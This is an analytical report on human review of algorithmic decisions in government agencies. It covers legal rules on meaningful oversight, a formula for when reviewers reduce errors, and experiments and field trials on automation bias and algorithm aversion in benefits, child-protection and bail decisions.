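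### The American and Canadian rules

In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025, replacing a 2024 version. It covers federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so the memorandum, unlike Article 22, gives agencies no reason to add a token reviewer to escape the rules.

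The memorandum gave agencies a year to put minimum practices in place, including testing before deployment, training for the people who operate the system, suitable human oversight, and, for people affected by a decision, timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing. The memorandum does not bind state and local bodies, so it would not have changed the rules for Pennsylvania's judges or Allegheny County's call screeners.

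Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires more human involvement in decisions with greater impact. In the 2021 wording that Green quotes, federal decisions with a high or very high impact needed "specific human intervention points", and "the final decision must be made by a human". The government has since revised the directive but kept the final human decision at those levels. Software can make lower-impact decisions alone. This is a sensible way to use reviewers' time, but the clerk who approved 90 cases at once could still meet the requirement for a final human decision.

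### What would make a review meaningful

None of the laws and guidance Green examined precisely defined "meaningful" oversight, but they shared three expectations. Reviewers should understand how the tool works, have the competence and authority to disagree with it, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the tool.

The EDPS goes further by defining meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. To know whether a review meets that standard, an agency has to compare decisions made with and without it; a job description is not enough. The clerk who reads the payslips but misses the second payday would probably pass the legal test but fail this one, because the review didn't improve the decision. The EDPS states that its paper does not interpret the law, so its definition is more useful for running an agency than for arguing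 a case in court.

The paper also argues that a decision can be automated even if a human supervises the system. By the time a recommendation reaches the clerk, the software has already chosen which data to use and drawn inferences from it. A clerk who accepts the result mainly because a computer produced it adds little to the decision. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants agencies to presume that the system is making the decisions and to apply safeguards accordingly.

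The EDPS also criticises the hope that systems will hand unusual cases to a person, since software must recognise such cases before it can pass them on. Its example is a welfare system that should alert an official when income records conflict with what the claimant declared. The payroll tool in the housing case does find a conflict, but treats it as a reason to stop the benefit, without indicating that the dates might explain it.

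Regulators have treated how often reviewers disagree with a tool as a sign of meaningful review. According to guidance that Green cites, a tool's decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with it too often. A high agreement rate is a useful warning sign, but the rate alone can't show whether review is meaningful. Suppose a tool is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases. A perfect reviewer would override those 20, a rate of 2%. A reviewer who rejected 20 cases at random would have the same rate, but on average would catch fewer than one of the errors and overturn more than 19 correct recommendations. An agency has to check whether the overrides were right, and a target for disagreement could make decisions worse.

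### Two objections to relying on review

Green collected 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other texts on human oversight of government algorithms and sorted them by what they emphasised.

| Emphasis | Documents | Typical form |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting solely automated decisions | 20 | Passed or proposed laws, such as the GDPR |
| Preserving human discretion | 14 | Court rulings and manuals for American risk assessments; Canada's directive |
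| Requiring "meaningful" human input | 7 | Mostly guidance from regulators and expert bodies |

The counts describe only this collection, not laws worldwide. Green found the documents through searches, earlier research and news stories. Ten of the documents concern American risk assessments in criminal justice and child welfare. The collection dates from 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal.

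Green's first objection is that people cannot do what these policies require. A restriction on solely automated decisions does little where a person already signs off every case, as in most courts and child-protection agencies. A right to human review afterwards helps only if the person harmed knows about it and has the means to use it. Rules that require discretion or "meaningful" input demand more of the reviewer, but Green concluded from the experiments and field studies then available that people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases.

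Green also makes a more general argument, taken from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. An agency often buys a tool because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which can be harder than making their own. This argument is persuasive when the reviewer and the tool have the same information, but less so when the reviewer has information the tool lacks, like the Allegheny workers who knew that a father was in jail. Such a reviewer only has to recognise the cases where the extra information matters, not predict better than the tool overall.

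The second objection is that a promise of review makes a faulty tool seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, but let judges use it at sentencing if they kept their discretion and received a list of warnings. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score that may not change any sentence cannot improve sentencing, and there is then no reason to use it. This argument goes a little too far, since a score could properly affect other sentences without affecting Loomis's. But Green is right that the court left judges to deal with defects they could not measure or repair.

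Agencies can also promote a tool as accurate, then point to human review when the tool is criticized. Austria's employment service promoted an algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, then described it as only a "second opinion" when critics raised its limitations.

### Evidence and public approval before use

Green's alternative is institutional oversight, which starts with the agency justifying the tool in writing. The agency would have to rule out uses that violate basic rights, however accurate the tool is. Green thinks police facial recognition is one such use. For other tools, the agency would assess how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests show that the tool can be trusted.

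In the housing case, adding up wages follows fixed rules, and Green would accept mostly automated decisions there if the tool proved reliable. Deciding whether a family's hardship justifies waiving a debt takes judgement, so a person would decide by default. If the tool were also unreliable, the agency should not use it for these decisions at all.

Green suggests testing whether a human check works through quick experiments, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the tool, followed by monitoring after launch. The payroll agency could give clerks old cases that included some four-weekly earners and count how many wrongful stops the clerks prevented.

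Public approval, the second stage, could take different forms. Cambridge, Massachusetts already has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments cannot use until the council has seen a public report and voted. For state and federal agencies, Green proposes a process like the one for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal and has to respond to comments.

The first stage seems the stronger part of the plan. It puts the burden of proof on the people who can change or withdraw the tool, and it would catch a review step that nobody had tested. Public approval is less certain to help. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission heard years of criticism and still ended up with a tool that judges found useless. Green could reasonably reply that evidence about how judges used the tool would have exposed the problem before launch. But a council with a long agenda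 can approve a technical report without examining it closely, and a small agency may not have the money for experiments.

### Why keep a person on each case

A well-tested, approved tool that is right in 98% of cases would still give 20 people in every 1,000 a wrong result. Green does not propose leaving these people to the software, and accepts, as Lipsky did, that fixed rules cannot cover every situation. Programmers can easily account for two paydays in one month once somebody has noticed the problem, but the form may have no field that fits a claimant who is hiding income from a violent partner.

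People care about how the state treats them as well as whether it reaches the right answer. Studies that Green cites found that people consider algorithmic decisions less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and find being judged by an algorithm dehumanising. These findings support a review in which someone considers the claimant's circumstances, but not the batch approval, which may be worse than open automation because the claimant wrongly believes that someone has looked at the case.

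The strongest practical reason for human review is that people need someone to appeal to. A reviewer on appeal has the claimant's own account, which the original clerk lacked. In the housing case, the woman could explain her pay dates in one phone call. But appeals help only people who notice the mistake and can pursue it, and the rent may fall due before anyone answers. These limits are a reason to check the most harmful decisions before they take effect, as Canada's directive requires, rather than rely on appeals alone.

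### Who answers for a review that fails

Legal responsibility for a bad system rests mainly with organisations. The GDPR places its duties on the body that decides how to use personal data, and the AI Act places them on the system's provider and the agency that uses it. A benefits clerk is not normally any of these. Victoria's privacy regulator likewise held the child-protection department responsible for the worker's use of ChatGPT. An agency may still discipline the employee. EU countries can also decide whether and how much public authorities can be fined.

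Blame for an AI system's mistakes often falls on the people who use it. Green recounts that after Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had also acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators deserved criticism for relying on such a match, but the department's leaders had chosen the system and kept it in use. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the operator's position in cases like this a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, an operator who had little control can absorb the blame and protect the system and its owners.

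A heavy caseload can put a benefits clerk in the same position. A clerk who has time to check only 45 of the day's 90 recommendations properly must sign the other 45 unread or miss the target. If the clerk signs them, the log will show 90 approvals under the clerk's name. Rejecting more recommendations is also risky, because the clerk will have to defend any rejection that turns out to be wrong.

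An agency that blames the clerk for signing without looking may damage its own defence, because it comes close to admitting that the review was a token gesture. If it was, the decision was solely automated and the agency needed a legal basis for making it that way.

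## Why reviewers miss an AI system's errors

Reviewers with enough time and authority can still make a tool's results worse. They correct some wrong outputs but also change some right ones, so an agency can end up with more mistakes than the tool would have made alone.

### When review reduces errors

Let e be the tool's error rate, h the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its right outputs that the reviewer spoils. The errors that remain are the wrong outputs the reviewer let through plus the right ones the reviewer changed:

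final error rate = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Review reduces errors only if reviewers correct more wrong recommendations than they introduce errors into right ones, which means eh must be greater than (1 − e)f, where e is the tool's error rate. For example, a hypothetical clerk corrects 60% of wrong recommendations (h = 0.6), wrongly changes 2% of right ones (f = 0.02), and reviews 1,000 cases from each of two tools.

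| | Tool wrong in 5% of cases | Tool wrong in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 50 | 20 |
| Errors the clerk corrects | 30 | 12 |
| Right recommendations the clerk spoils | 19 | 19.6 |
| Errors after review | 39 (3.9%) | 27.6 (2.76%) |

The clerk is equally careful with both tools, but the review reduces the number of errors in one tool's output and increases it in the other's. The review removes as many errors as it adds when the tool's error rate is f/(h + f), here about 3.2%. An agency that upgrades to a more accurate tool could fall below that rate without noticing, because the review itself has not changed.

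An error count treats all errors as equally bad, but they rarely are. Suppose the 12 errors the clerk corrects with the better tool are wrongful stops of housing benefit, and the 19.6 new ones are overpayments that the agency can recover later. The review is then worth having if a wrongful stop does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as an overpayment, which seems likely when the rent is due.

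The formula also shows why catching errors is too low a standard. A suspicious reviewer can raise h by rejecting more outputs, right and wrong alike, but this also raises f. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, ranks "error detection" below "synergy", in which the overseer corrects wrong outputs and relies on right ones well enough that person and AI together do better than either alone.

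### How often people and AI do better together

In experiments, people and AI working together rarely do better than both people alone and AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people, the AI and the two together performed. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations (plausible range 0.07 to 0.39), a small loss. It did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large gain.

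The right comparison depends on what the agency is deciding. If a person has to make the decision anyway, as a judge does at sentencing, the useful comparison is with that person working alone, and on average the tool helped. If the agency presents the person as a safeguard on the tool, the comparison should be with the tool alone. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations where the AI was better than people, but where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46.

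For example, one experiment in the collection used an AI that was right 73% of the time, both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone judged 55% of the hotel reviews correctly. With the AI's help they reached 69%, still below the AI alone. With birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with help. By the formula, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes about birds. With hotel reviews, they must have replaced at least 5% of its right answers with wrong ones, and more if they corrected any of its mistakes.

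Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. If so, when an agency buys a tool because it predicts better than its staff, those staff may be poor at judging when to overrule it. This would support the argument that Green took from Bainbridge. Laboratory work on criminal justice is consistent with this. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judging, describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which advice made people's predictions more accurate, but they still did significantly worse than the algorithm.

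Nearly all the variation between results came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular benefits office. Some of the variation came from the type of task. The combination lost 0.27 when people chose from fixed options, as a clerk does with a recommendation, but gained 0.19 when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain is based on only 34 results, so the true effect could be zero. The experiments also predate most of today's language models.

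### Following wrong advice

Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice, as when a clerk stops a benefit even though the payslips explain the high income. It can also lead them to overlook a problem because the tool raised no alert. Nearly all the experiments test the first kind of error, because a wrong recommendation is much easier to set up than a missing alert.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to benefits work. Between May and July 2025, the researchers gave 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps to 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits, who help people apply for benefits but do not work for the government. The questions were deliberately hard, based on mistakes that government eligibility workers make. A control group answered unaided, while 94 caseworkers saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each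 question. Language models generated the suggestions in advance, and experts checked them. The researchers could therefore show a right or a wrong suggestion for each question and set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

On the 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion, unaided caseworkers got 38% right. A right suggestion raised accuracy to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it to about 20%.

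Some caseworkers who followed wrong suggestions would have been wrong anyway. But on the easy questions, which at least three-quarters of the control group got right, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds. Many caseworkers must therefore have given up an answer they would have reached by themselves. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, however, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

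The caseworkers also could not judge how accurate the chatbot was. Their estimates had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04), and they followed it about as often whatever its quality. Years of experience made little difference.

On the 35 questions, caseworkers ended up right in about 20% of cases where the chatbot was wrong (h = 0.2) and wrong in 27% of cases where it was right (f = 0.27). Under the formula, a person's involvement would then reduce the chatbot's errors only if it was wrong more than 57% of the time. The real chatbot that inspired the study was right on 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions. Caseworkers were poor at checking the chatbot's answers, although they did much better with it than without it.

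Army cadets were better at resisting wrong advice, on a very different task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Each cadet gave an answer, saw advice that was randomly right or wrong, and could then switch. The study compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under, with some university education, who had done the same task in nine countries in 2022. When an AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the estimated chance of switching to the wrong answer was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task.

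Cadets also switched more often when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The description made little difference among the public. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' performance, but the groups also differed in nationality and in how much AI they had encountered by the time of the survey, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training.

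### Rejecting right advice

A reviewer who distrusts the tool raises f. Experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in 2015 suggested one reason for this distrust, which is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing either make the same mistake. Distrust can have serious consequences. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew had rejected the ship's correct identification of it as civilian.

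The food-stamp caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. With a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time, they averaged about 76% accuracy. Even on hard questions, where unaided caseworkers scored 22%, those with a perfect chatbot scored only 65%. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it to lack of trust. Inattention could be another cause, since 37% of participants failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions closely.

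Kahn and colleagues report even more aversion, with both cadets and the public rejecting correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is probably much too high, because it seems to include many people whose first answer was already right. They counted anyone who kept their first answer after correct advice as having rejected it. They say they limited the test to advice that contradicted the first answer, but the 1,592 trials for the public are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether or not it contradicted that answer.

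The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination, and it too found them reluctant to follow advice. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done many sums or repaid a lot.

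About a third of participants chose between applicants without AI help. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. Most participants would have earned more by following either AI than they did with their own choices. But when the AI clearly graded one applicant higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. They followed the fair AI no more than the generic one, and earned no more with AI than without it.

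The AI's influence was weak but still enough to pass on the discrimination. Professionals who chose without AI somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also made professionals less likely to choose Italians. It had these effects even though the researchers had warned participants that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

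Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. That fairly describes how little people relied on the advice, but it could mislead readers about safety, because an overseer who ignores most of a biased tool's recommendations can still discriminate more than one who never saw them. Nobody had asked the participants to prevent discrimination, and they were paid only for picking good performers. In later interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override the tool. A benefits clerk with a processing target is in a similar position.

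### Following advice that fits one's beliefs

Automation bias and algorithm aversion describe how much people rely on advice in general, while selective adherence describes which advice they follow. Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

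In the first experiment, 605 participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The third repeated the design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. They also did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert, but they were no more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to the minority.

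Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal had made the civil servants more alert. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and their use of a discriminatory risk algorithm had become public shortly before the experiment. This is plausible, but the experiment had no earlier group of civil servants to compare them with. The civil servants may also have given the answers they knew to be acceptable, which is easier in a survey about one imaginary teacher than at the end of a long day of real cases.

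In the finding on automation bias, people deferred to an algorithm no more than to a human expert, but they may still have deferred too much to both. In a 2022 study by Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, however, people trusted algorithmic risk assessments more than expert ones, even after learning that the algorithm did no better than ordinary people.

*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers trusted and followed a mock predictive policing system when it agreed with their professional intuition. Explanations of the advice did not affect their trust. It is reasonable to trust advice more when it matches one's own judgement, since agreement between two competent sources is some evidence that both are right. But officers who follow a tool only when they already agree with it will make the same decisions they would have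 made without it. They will correct its errors only where their own judgement is right, and will also reject correct advice that they wrongly disagree with.

The Joint Research Centre's results on selective adherence are mixed. Gaudeul and colleagues write that people followed the generic AI more often when it matched their preferences. But in their analysis, participants' stated preferences influenced their choices equally with either AI or with none. Selective adherence is therefore less firmly established than the Dutch studies of teachers and police might suggest, and it may depend on how strongly a case evokes a stereotype.

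The food-stamp experiment shows that the same group can trust AI both too much and too little, so studies that find one don't necessarily contradict studies that find the other. Caseworkers followed wrong advice on questions they could have answered themselves and rejected correct advice on questions they couldn't. These mistakes don't cancel out, because following wrong advice lowers h and rejecting correct advice raises f. Urging staff to trust the tool more, or less, would probably fix one problem and worsen the other.

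### Rare errors, heavy caseloads and missing information

People looking for something rare tend to miss it. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelled images for an AI system, and the researchers varied how common the target was. As it became more common, people missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms. In one experiment, when only 10% of images contained the target, people missed it in more than half of those images. Pooling several people's answers did not help in that condition, since most people made the same mistake. A second reviewer working under the same conditions as the first might not help much either.

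A good scoring tool is wrong in fewer than 10% of cases, so h is likely to fall as the tool improves. The false-alarm result suggests that f will fall too. Suppose that with the better tool in the table, which is wrong in 2% of cases, the clerk corrects only 30% of wrong recommendations but wrongly changes only 1% of right ones. The final error rate is 2.38%, which is lower than when the clerk was more vigilant but still higher than the tool's own.

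Trust built over many correct outputs has a similar effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A visible failure may restore attention, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained a silent defect, meaning one with no outward sign. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between, a large gap though the numbers are small. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident, and seeing the previous round's outcome did not correct this.

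If an overworked clerk has time to read only half the cases and approves the rest unread, both h and f are halved, because the unread cases get no corrections and no new mistakes. For the tool that is wrong in 5% of cases, the final error rate rises from 3.9% to 4.45%. On this arithmetic, overwork reduces the effect of review, whether good or bad. It does further harm if hurrying also makes the clerk worse at the cases they do read. None of these experiments varied caseloads, so the best evidence on workload in this report still comes from the Dutch nurses, who used far more workarounds on busier shifts.

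Even an attentive reviewer has little chance of catching an error without independent information. In the harder rounds of the aircraft experiment, the researchers completely hid one of the three identifying features. They left those rounds out of their test for automation bias because nobody could have checked the advice. A benefits clerk who sees a name and a score but no payslips has the same problem with every case.

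The Joint Research Centre's participants had a milder version of the problem. They saw the same six facts about each applicant that the generic AI had used. The fair AI had used only four, so its users had two extra facts, the applicant's gender and nationality, which they were not supposed to use. In the interviews, professionals said they added value by assessing a candidate's particular situation and "soft" qualities, which the experiment gave them no way to do. The experiment was therefore a hard test for human judgement, but a realistic one for an agency that shows its reviewers only the information that went into the tool.

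### From experiments to daily casework

In the experiments, food-stamp caseworkers spent about 37 seconds on each question, and the cadets had seven or ten seconds to study an aircraft. Real decisions about benefits or child protection can involve reading a long file, making a phone call and asking a colleague's opinion. Caseworkers who can gather more information should catch errors that participants in an experiment could not, as Allegheny's screeners did when they discounted the father in jail.

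In other ways, the experiments probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Many participants saw advice that was wrong far more often than most agencies would accept. The aircraft advice was wrong about half the time, and 43 of the 94 caseworkers with a chatbot had one that was wrong on at least three of the 45 questions. Someone who reviews a tool that is wrong once in 200 cases may go days without seeing an error, and an experiment lasting under an hour can't show how that affects attention. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that automation bias could grow as officials become used to AI.

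Participants also risked much less by disagreeing with the tool than staff do. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, they could lose some pay, but no manager tracked their overrides and no child could be harmed by a wrong answer. Higher stakes might make people more careful, or might make them follow the tool because a mistake is easier to defend if the tool made it too. An experiment with imaginary cases cannot show which would happen.

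Office routines can also determine which outputs staff check at all. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found from transcripts of real case discussions that workers disregarded mid-range scores. If a dangerous case wrongly gets such a score, the score may not prompt a closer look. Experiments with planted recommendations are poorly suited to detecting this kind of error.

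Even when predictions change what caseworkers believe, caseworkers may not change their work as intended. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) gave caseworkers in public employment agencies predictions of how long job seekers would stay unemployed, hoping to direct more effort to people at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers revised their beliefs and changed how they worked, but not in the way the predictions were meant to encourage.

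## What human review has achieved in courts, child protection and welfare offices

An ideal test of human review would divide real cases at random into three groups: one decided by staff alone, one by the tool alone, and one by staff who can see the tool's output. Researchers can rarely include the tool-only group, because the law or the agency requires a person to decide. Field trials can therefore show directly whether a scoring tool helps staff, but researchers have to estimate whether staff improve on the tool.

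### A child-protection trial in Colorado

The best evidence that staff and a scoring tool can work well together comes from a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, which Grimon and Mills (2026) report in *Better Together?* The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children whom callers had reported as possible victims of abuse or neglect. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers reviewed the new reports and decided which families to investigate. They chose about 30%.

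For randomly chosen households, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child, which predicted how likely the county was to remove the child from home within two years. The prediction relied mostly on the household's past contact with child protection and did not take the new allegation into account. After the team heard the full allegation read aloud, one member, usually the supervisor, opened the tool, which displayed the household's highest score most prominently. A corner of the screen converted scores into probabilities, such as 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for 20. Teams knew what kinds of information the tool used, but it did not explain individual scores. For the control group, the same screen showed no score.

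The tool gave a score but no recommendation, and nobody had to use it. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they had access to it. Use was probably higher, since a team could read a score without recording it.

Grimon and Mills then followed the children in statewide hospital records, which the tool's developers had not had. Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17 for the other children. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time (p = 0.068), so this result alone is only suggestive.

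An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment gives somewhat firmer evidence. It fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), about a ninth of the gap between children whom the county removed from home during the trial and the rest. All six measures moved in the same direction. The researchers had chosen the six in advance but not the method of combining them, which weakens the result a little, although other methods gave similar answers. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by 60%, but the researchers had not planned that test. They found no clear change in removals or repeat reports, but the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

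The teams seem to have achieved this by making better choices among families with similar scores. They did not do it by following the scores, since they investigated no more families than before, and no more of the high-scoring ones. Children they decided not to investigate came to less harm than uninvestigated children in the control group. Investigators, who did not normally see the score, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% in the control group.

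Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams from having to piece together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. When teams had the tool, their discussion notes mentioned siblings and custody slightly more often, and used words such as "new" and "prior" slightly more often too. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where there was uncertainty in the notes or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. This explanation is plausible, but the changes in the notes were small, and the researchers can't rule out that seeing any score would have drawn attention to family history.

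The results on equality are much less certain. The gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others shrank by 50% to 80%, but these changes could be due to chance. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which the researchers have since traced to a problem with a statistical command. In the control group, low-scoring Black children were much more likely to be investigated than other low-scoring children. When teams had the tool, the likelihood was about equal. However, the sample included only about 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had little more than 20.

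Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics developed the tool, and the centre also supplied the trial's scores and its record of which households were in which group. A coding error by the centre affected how a small share of households were assigned, and the analysis corrects for this. The study is part of a wider research programme on risk modelling that Vaithianathan leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein. Grimon and Mills disclose the connection, registered the trial in advance and measured harm with outside data, all of which strengthen the study. A second trial by a team with no link to the developers would still be valuable, especially as several of the main results are close to the threshold of statistical significance.

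### How the tool might have done alone

State law requires the county to investigate some allegations whatever the family's history, so the county could not let the tool decide. Grimon and Mills instead simulated what would happen if it did. They ranked the children in the control group by score, assumed the county would investigate the top 30%, and worked out each child's outcome.

| | Tool would investigate | Tool would not investigate |
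|---|---|---|
| **Team investigated** | Use the real outcome | Assume the child would have been no worse off without the investigation |
| **Team did not investigate** | Take the real outcome and subtract an assumed benefit from investigation | Use the real outcome |

The researchers' assumption in the top right cell favours the tool, because they counted every investigation that the tool would have skipped as useless. For the bottom left cell, they tried a range of benefits. With realistic values, the teams that had the tool did slightly better than the tool alone, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

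According to the paper's abstract, people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation. The simulation supports a weaker claim about harm to children, that automation would not clearly have done better even on generous assumptions. The evidence is stronger on who gets investigated. The tool alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than the staff did, and this calculation needs no assumption about what an investigation achieves.

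The researchers also asked whether the county should require investigations at the highest scores, as Allegheny County does by default. Children with a score of 20 whom teams did not investigate later suffered far more harm than average when teams worked without the tool, but only slightly more when teams had it. A mandatory rule might therefore have helped teams that couldn't see the score, but it would have added much less for teams that could.

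### Why courts cannot see what would have happened

Hospital records covered every child in Colorado, whether or not anyone investigated their case. Outcomes are harder to measure in courts, because when a judge detains someone before trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court or committed a crime if released.

Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 people, and a judge releases 88 of them and detains 12. Of the 88, 15 miss a hearing or are arrested again. These records don't show how the 12 would have behaved if released, because the judge may have detained them over a real danger that the score left out, such as a threat to a witness, or over something irrelevant. Applying the same rate to the 12 would suggest that about two of them would have missed a hearing or been arrested again and that the other ten detentions were unnecessary, but this assumes that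 the two groups were alike.

A randomised trial partly solves the problem. If chance decides in which cases the judge sees a score, both groups should contain about the same proportion of people who would offend if released. If fewer people are released and then offend in the group with scores, the judge must have detained more of the would-be offenders in that group. Researchers can therefore work out the difference in the number of wrong decisions between the groups, even though they cannot count the wrong decisions in either one.

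### The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first such trial in a criminal court. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and roughly eight facts about criminal history to score an arrested person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A further formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the supporting criminal history only if the case number was even. In every case, the judge then either released the person on a signed promise to return or demanded cash bail.

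Early data on 1,891 cases showed almost no difference in the judge's decisions or in new crimes. The judge accepted a signed promise in 74.4% of cases with the printout and 74.8% without it. About 27% of people in the first group and 28% in the second later committed a new crime.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used slightly updated data and the reasoning about would-be offenders to compare errors. It found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions when the judge saw the PSA's recommendations. It also estimated that following the recommendations alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because more people who would not have offended would have faced cash bail. So the judge probably did protect people from a tool that was too harsh. However, the judge did so about as well without seeing the tool,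 so this protection is a poor argument for buying it.

The trial's null result gives little reason to expect a large benefit from the tool, but it doesn't rule out a useful one. By a rough calculation from the early counts for new crimes, the share of wrong decisions fell by about two percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven points either way.

Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that only one judge took part. Almost two thousand cases can show how that judge behaved, but not much about how judges vary. Raji and Liu add that a judge who gets a score in only half of cases may disregard it to treat everyone consistently, and might use it more if it came with every case. They support this with psychological research and simulations rather than a new trial. The same objection applies to Colorado, where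 teams also switched between cases with and without a score. If the objection is right, both trials may have understated the tools' effect in regular use.

The two trials differed in so many ways that it is hard to say why only one found a benefit. The Colorado tool may have helped because it condensed a long history that five people would otherwise have had to look up, while the PSA summarised a handful of facts that may have been easier for a judge to weigh. The Colorado teams also discussed each case and reached a unanimous decision, which may explain the difference.

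### Which judges improve on the tool

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is a much larger study, covering 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a mid-Atlantic American city from 2016 to 2020. The judges overrode the tool in 18% of cases. They released people in 54% of the cases where it recommended detention, and detained people in 12% of those where it recommended release.

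A strict judge may often override a tool without being any worse at predicting who will offend. To separate skill from strictness, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

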